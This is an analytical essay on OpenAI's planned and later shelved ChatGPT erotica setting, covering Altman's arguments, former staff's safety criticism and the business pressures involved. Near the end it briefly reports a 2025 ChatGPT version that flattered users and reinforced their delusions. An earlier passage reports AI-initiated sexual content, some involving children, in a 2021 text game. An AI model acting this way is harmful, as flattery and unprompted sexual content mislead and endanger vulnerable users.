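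Abram asked for a specific case. Altman thought for five seconds and said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Abram said such an avatar seemed likely to increase the time people spent. Altman replied, "Apparently, it does."

He was probably thinking of Ani, the highly sexualised anime character that xAI had recently added to Grok. "Apparently" suggests that he was relying on what he had heard about other companies' products rather than on tests of ChatGPT. Even so, he plainly believed that a sexual companion would raise usage, and gave it as an example of something that would be good for growth and bad for users. Two months later he promised erotica, which 404 Media understandably called a "cash grab".

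Still, an avatar of that kind is a different product from a setting that permits erotica on request. An animated character can flirt with a user who didn't ask for it, and its maker can design it to hold that user's attention. The strings in the Android app describe language that a user has to ask for. Altman could have refused to build the avatar and agreed to allow the setting without contradicting himself.

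Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, made a similar distinction after the October announcement. 404 Media quotes Askell as saying that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romantic relationships, and that the relationships were more worrying, mostly because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". Askell works for a competitor, but the remark suggests a better version of the commercial criticism of OpenAI. If OpenAI raises its prices, somebody in love with a particular chatbot can't replace it elsewhere, as somebody who only wants a dirty story could.

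The timing also gives the critics some support. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Altman announced the plan amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. In December, as Becher notes, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, asking for better personalisation, more speed and reliability, and for ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions. This is consistent with a company worried about losing users. But OpenAI had raised the idea of allowing adult content in May 2024, more than a year before Ani existed, so the plan can't have begun as an answer to xAI, though competition may have affected its timing more than the idea itself.

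### Two safety specialists

Some of the criticism came from people who had worked on these questions at OpenAI. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team in 2021, wrote about the experience in a New York Times essay in October 2025. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the essay as *Moral hazard*.

An important OpenAI customer ran a text adventure game on the company's models, and Adler's team had discovered that players' stories kept turning into sexual fantasies, including some about children and violent abductions. Players started some of these and the AI started others. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of argument about users' freedom, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler writes that the team worried less about the erotica itself than about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, and thought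 it lacked the tools to manage this safely.

Four and a half years later, Altman announced that OpenAI had the tools, but Adler wanted evidence. OpenAI had just published figures on how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but no earlier figures for comparison, so nobody outside the company could tell whether things had improved. Adler proposed regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those other technology companies already publish on other kinds of safety.

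This is a fair demand, and it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. Adler had left the company before the 2025 decision, and he blames competition between AI companies more than a wish to profit from lonely people. In *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough*, the Center for Humane Technology drew the same lesson from the essay and called for laws. The events of 2021 are even slight evidence against the charge of greed, since OpenAI was willing to restrict what a prominent customer's players could do. But it was a much smaller company then, with less to lose and far lower expenses.

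Ryan Beiermeister's case is harder to assess. She was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, and her team shaped the rules for what ChatGPT may do. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, after she opposed adult mode. According to TechRadar's summary, she warned colleagues that the company's methods for blocking child exploitation content were not strong enough. She also reportedly thought that keeping teenagers away from adult material would be much harder than executives believed.

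According to the Journal, OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* prints both statements.

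TechRadar called the timing a red flag. The timing justifies questions but little more, because someone in charge of product policy is likely to be in a dispute over some product at any given time. No public evidence settles whether the allegation was true or whether her objections played a part. Even if OpenAI did dismiss her for opposing adult mode, that would not explain why it wanted the feature so badly.

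Her reported warnings were about how well the safeguards worked, so their merit doesn't depend on how she came to leave. Much of what stopped adult mode two months later was the kind of trouble she is said to have predicted.

### OpenAI's case

Altman defended the plan on principle. As AI becomes more important in people's lives, he wrote, "freedom for people to use AI in the ways that they want" is part of OpenAI's mission. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the rest of his argument. He said OpenAI was not the "moral police" and wanted to set boundaries for adult material similar to those society already sets with R-rated films. OpenAI would still forbid content that harms other people and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently from everyone else. It would put safety before freedom for teenagers, and adults would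 get erotica only if they asked for it.

This principle has considerable merit. Adults can legally buy a romance novel with explicit scenes in most bookshops, and few people think the bookseller should question them about their emotional state. TechRadar conceded that the principle sounded reasonable in the same article that called Beiermeister's departure a red flag. The principle also wasn't new in October, since OpenAI had relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content in February 2025, in what Nolan describes as a move away from "AI paternalism".

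The suspicion that OpenAI wanted the money doesn't refute the principle of adult freedom either, since booksellers also want to make money. Whether adult mode harmed people would have mattered much more than OpenAI's motive for offering it. Motive matters mainly for predicting what the company would have done next. If OpenAI cared about how much time people spent on ChatGPT, it might have been tempted to advertise the setting, switch it on by default or let ChatGPT steer an ordinary chat towards sex. It would have had no reason to do any of these if it cared only about adult freedom.

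Altman's case is weakest where it assumes that something is good for adults because they ask for it. An adult may freely turn on the setting and later find it hard to give up. Adler worried about this in 2021, and OpenAI's advisers had the same concern. Mark Cuban, whose best-known objection was that children would get access, also wrote that he wasn't sure the setting couldn't "psychologically damage young adults", who would pass any age check.

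OpenAI had also respected only some of its adult users' wishes. Two weeks before the leak, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT even though thousands of paying adults had begged to keep it. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but the removal was inconsistent with "treat adults like adults".

### The delay and the shelving

Adult mode had already missed its December date when OpenAI postponed it again in early March 2026. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". Android Authority lists that work as improvements to ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, more personalisation and a "more proactive" experience. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*, the spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

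Android Authority concluded that the team seemed to be changing its priorities rather than facing obstacles. TechRadar suspected that OpenAI might want to avoid another controversy, since it was already being criticized for a deal with the American military.

Both explanations soon looked incomplete. On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature, known internally as "Citron mode", on hold indefinitely, which OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson said there was "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

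The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's account. OpenAI had trained its models for years to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to get them to produce it reliably. When the engineers trained them on material that included sex, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. The age check was also still making too many mistakes.

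Some employees could not see how an erotic chatbot fitted a mission to benefit humanity. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for something with a "relatively small upside". TechSpot connects their worry to Grok, which users had recently prompted to undress people, including minors, in photographs. The scandal had brought bans in some regions and threats of legal action against xAI.

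OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding what to do with the product. This may well be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was cutting back products that had nothing to do with emotional attachment at the same time. Two days earlier it had announced that it was closing Sora, its video app, and Disney's planned $1 billion investment in the company collapsed as a result. It had also scaled back Instant Checkout, a feature for shopping inside ChatGPT.

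A business explanation covers all three. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the shelving should be seen first as "simply a pure business decision", much like the end of Sora. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to frighten investors with "legal, regulatory, or political uncertainty". Ji gave more weight to public pressure over children and mental health, which had been growing since October. The two accounts are compatible, since public pressure also frightens investors.

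Nobody outside OpenAI can rank these causes with any confidence. If investors had been keen, the engineering problems might only have delayed adult mode by a few months. Investors might have put up with a few bad headlines if the product had worked and looked likely to earn billions. But the feature didn't work properly, OpenAI's own advisers opposed it, and it would not have earned much.

### After the reversal

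OpenAI shelved the plan within a month of Android Authority's "first step" headline. If its losses had been pushing it towards erotica, the pressure should have grown during 2026. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, calculates that OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $5.7 billion. According to Sacra, another research firm, the Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would bring in from 2026 to 2030.

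OpenAI sought revenue mainly from businesses. Sacra estimates that business customers provided more than half of the company's revenue by the summer, and that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August. Adult mode remained on hold. In September A Crítica still described OpenAI as studying how to offer such content to adults, and OpenAI does not appear to have released the mode or announced a new date since.

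The critics were wrong about where OpenAI was heading, at least for now, but they may have been right about how it makes decisions. The investors who objected to adult mode weighed its likely income against the damage to the brand, and that judgment could change if the filters improved, the age check became reliable or a rival made a fortune from romance. OpenAI has never renounced the idea. The Next Web thought that lawsuits, investors and dissent among staff had begun to act as a corrective, but doubted whether they would do so reliably. They worked here partly because erotica is embarrassing, so a feature that kept people talking without embarrassing anybody would face much less resistance.

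OpenAI was working on features that might fit that description. In March it postponed adult mode in favour of a better personality, more personalisation and a more proactive ChatGPT. Most users would probably welcome these changes, which are also useful for everyday tasks such as planning a week's meals. But they would also make ChatGPT a better companion, because a chatbot that suits someone's temperament, remembers their troubles and starts conversations has more of what people look for in a partner than one that can only write sex scenes.

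Warmth may also be good for business. The Decoder reports claims that GPT-5, which many users found cold, slowed ChatGPT's growth and that the "warmer" models 5.1 and 5.2 revived it. Altman told staff in a memo that ChatGPT was again growing by 10 per cent a month. The newer models differed from GPT-5 in other ways, so their warmth may not explain the recovery. But OpenAI expected its consumer business to bring in around $150 billion by 2030, more than any other part of the company, so it has a strong interest in whatever makes people like ChatGPT.

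By August, at least one critic was making the charge about ChatGPT's personality rather than erotica. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, published the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Elgan (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had barred the teenage version from suggesting it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan took this as an admission that OpenAI knows such behaviour is harmful, can switch it off and leaves it on for adults because harm is profitable.

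The rule shows that OpenAI thinks it can restrict the behaviour, though the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests found that it only partly succeeded. The claim about profit doesn't follow, because a company could have left the warmth in for adults either to protect their freedom or to sell them more subscriptions. OpenAI could again reply that it treats adults like adults, and that many of them enjoy a chatbot that speaks with some feeling.

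OpenAI has a mixed record of handling problems caused by ChatGPT's warmth. In the spring of 2025 it withdrew a version that had flattered users and reinforced their delusions, but Adler points out that it had released that version without running a test for flattery that would have cost less than $10 in computing power.
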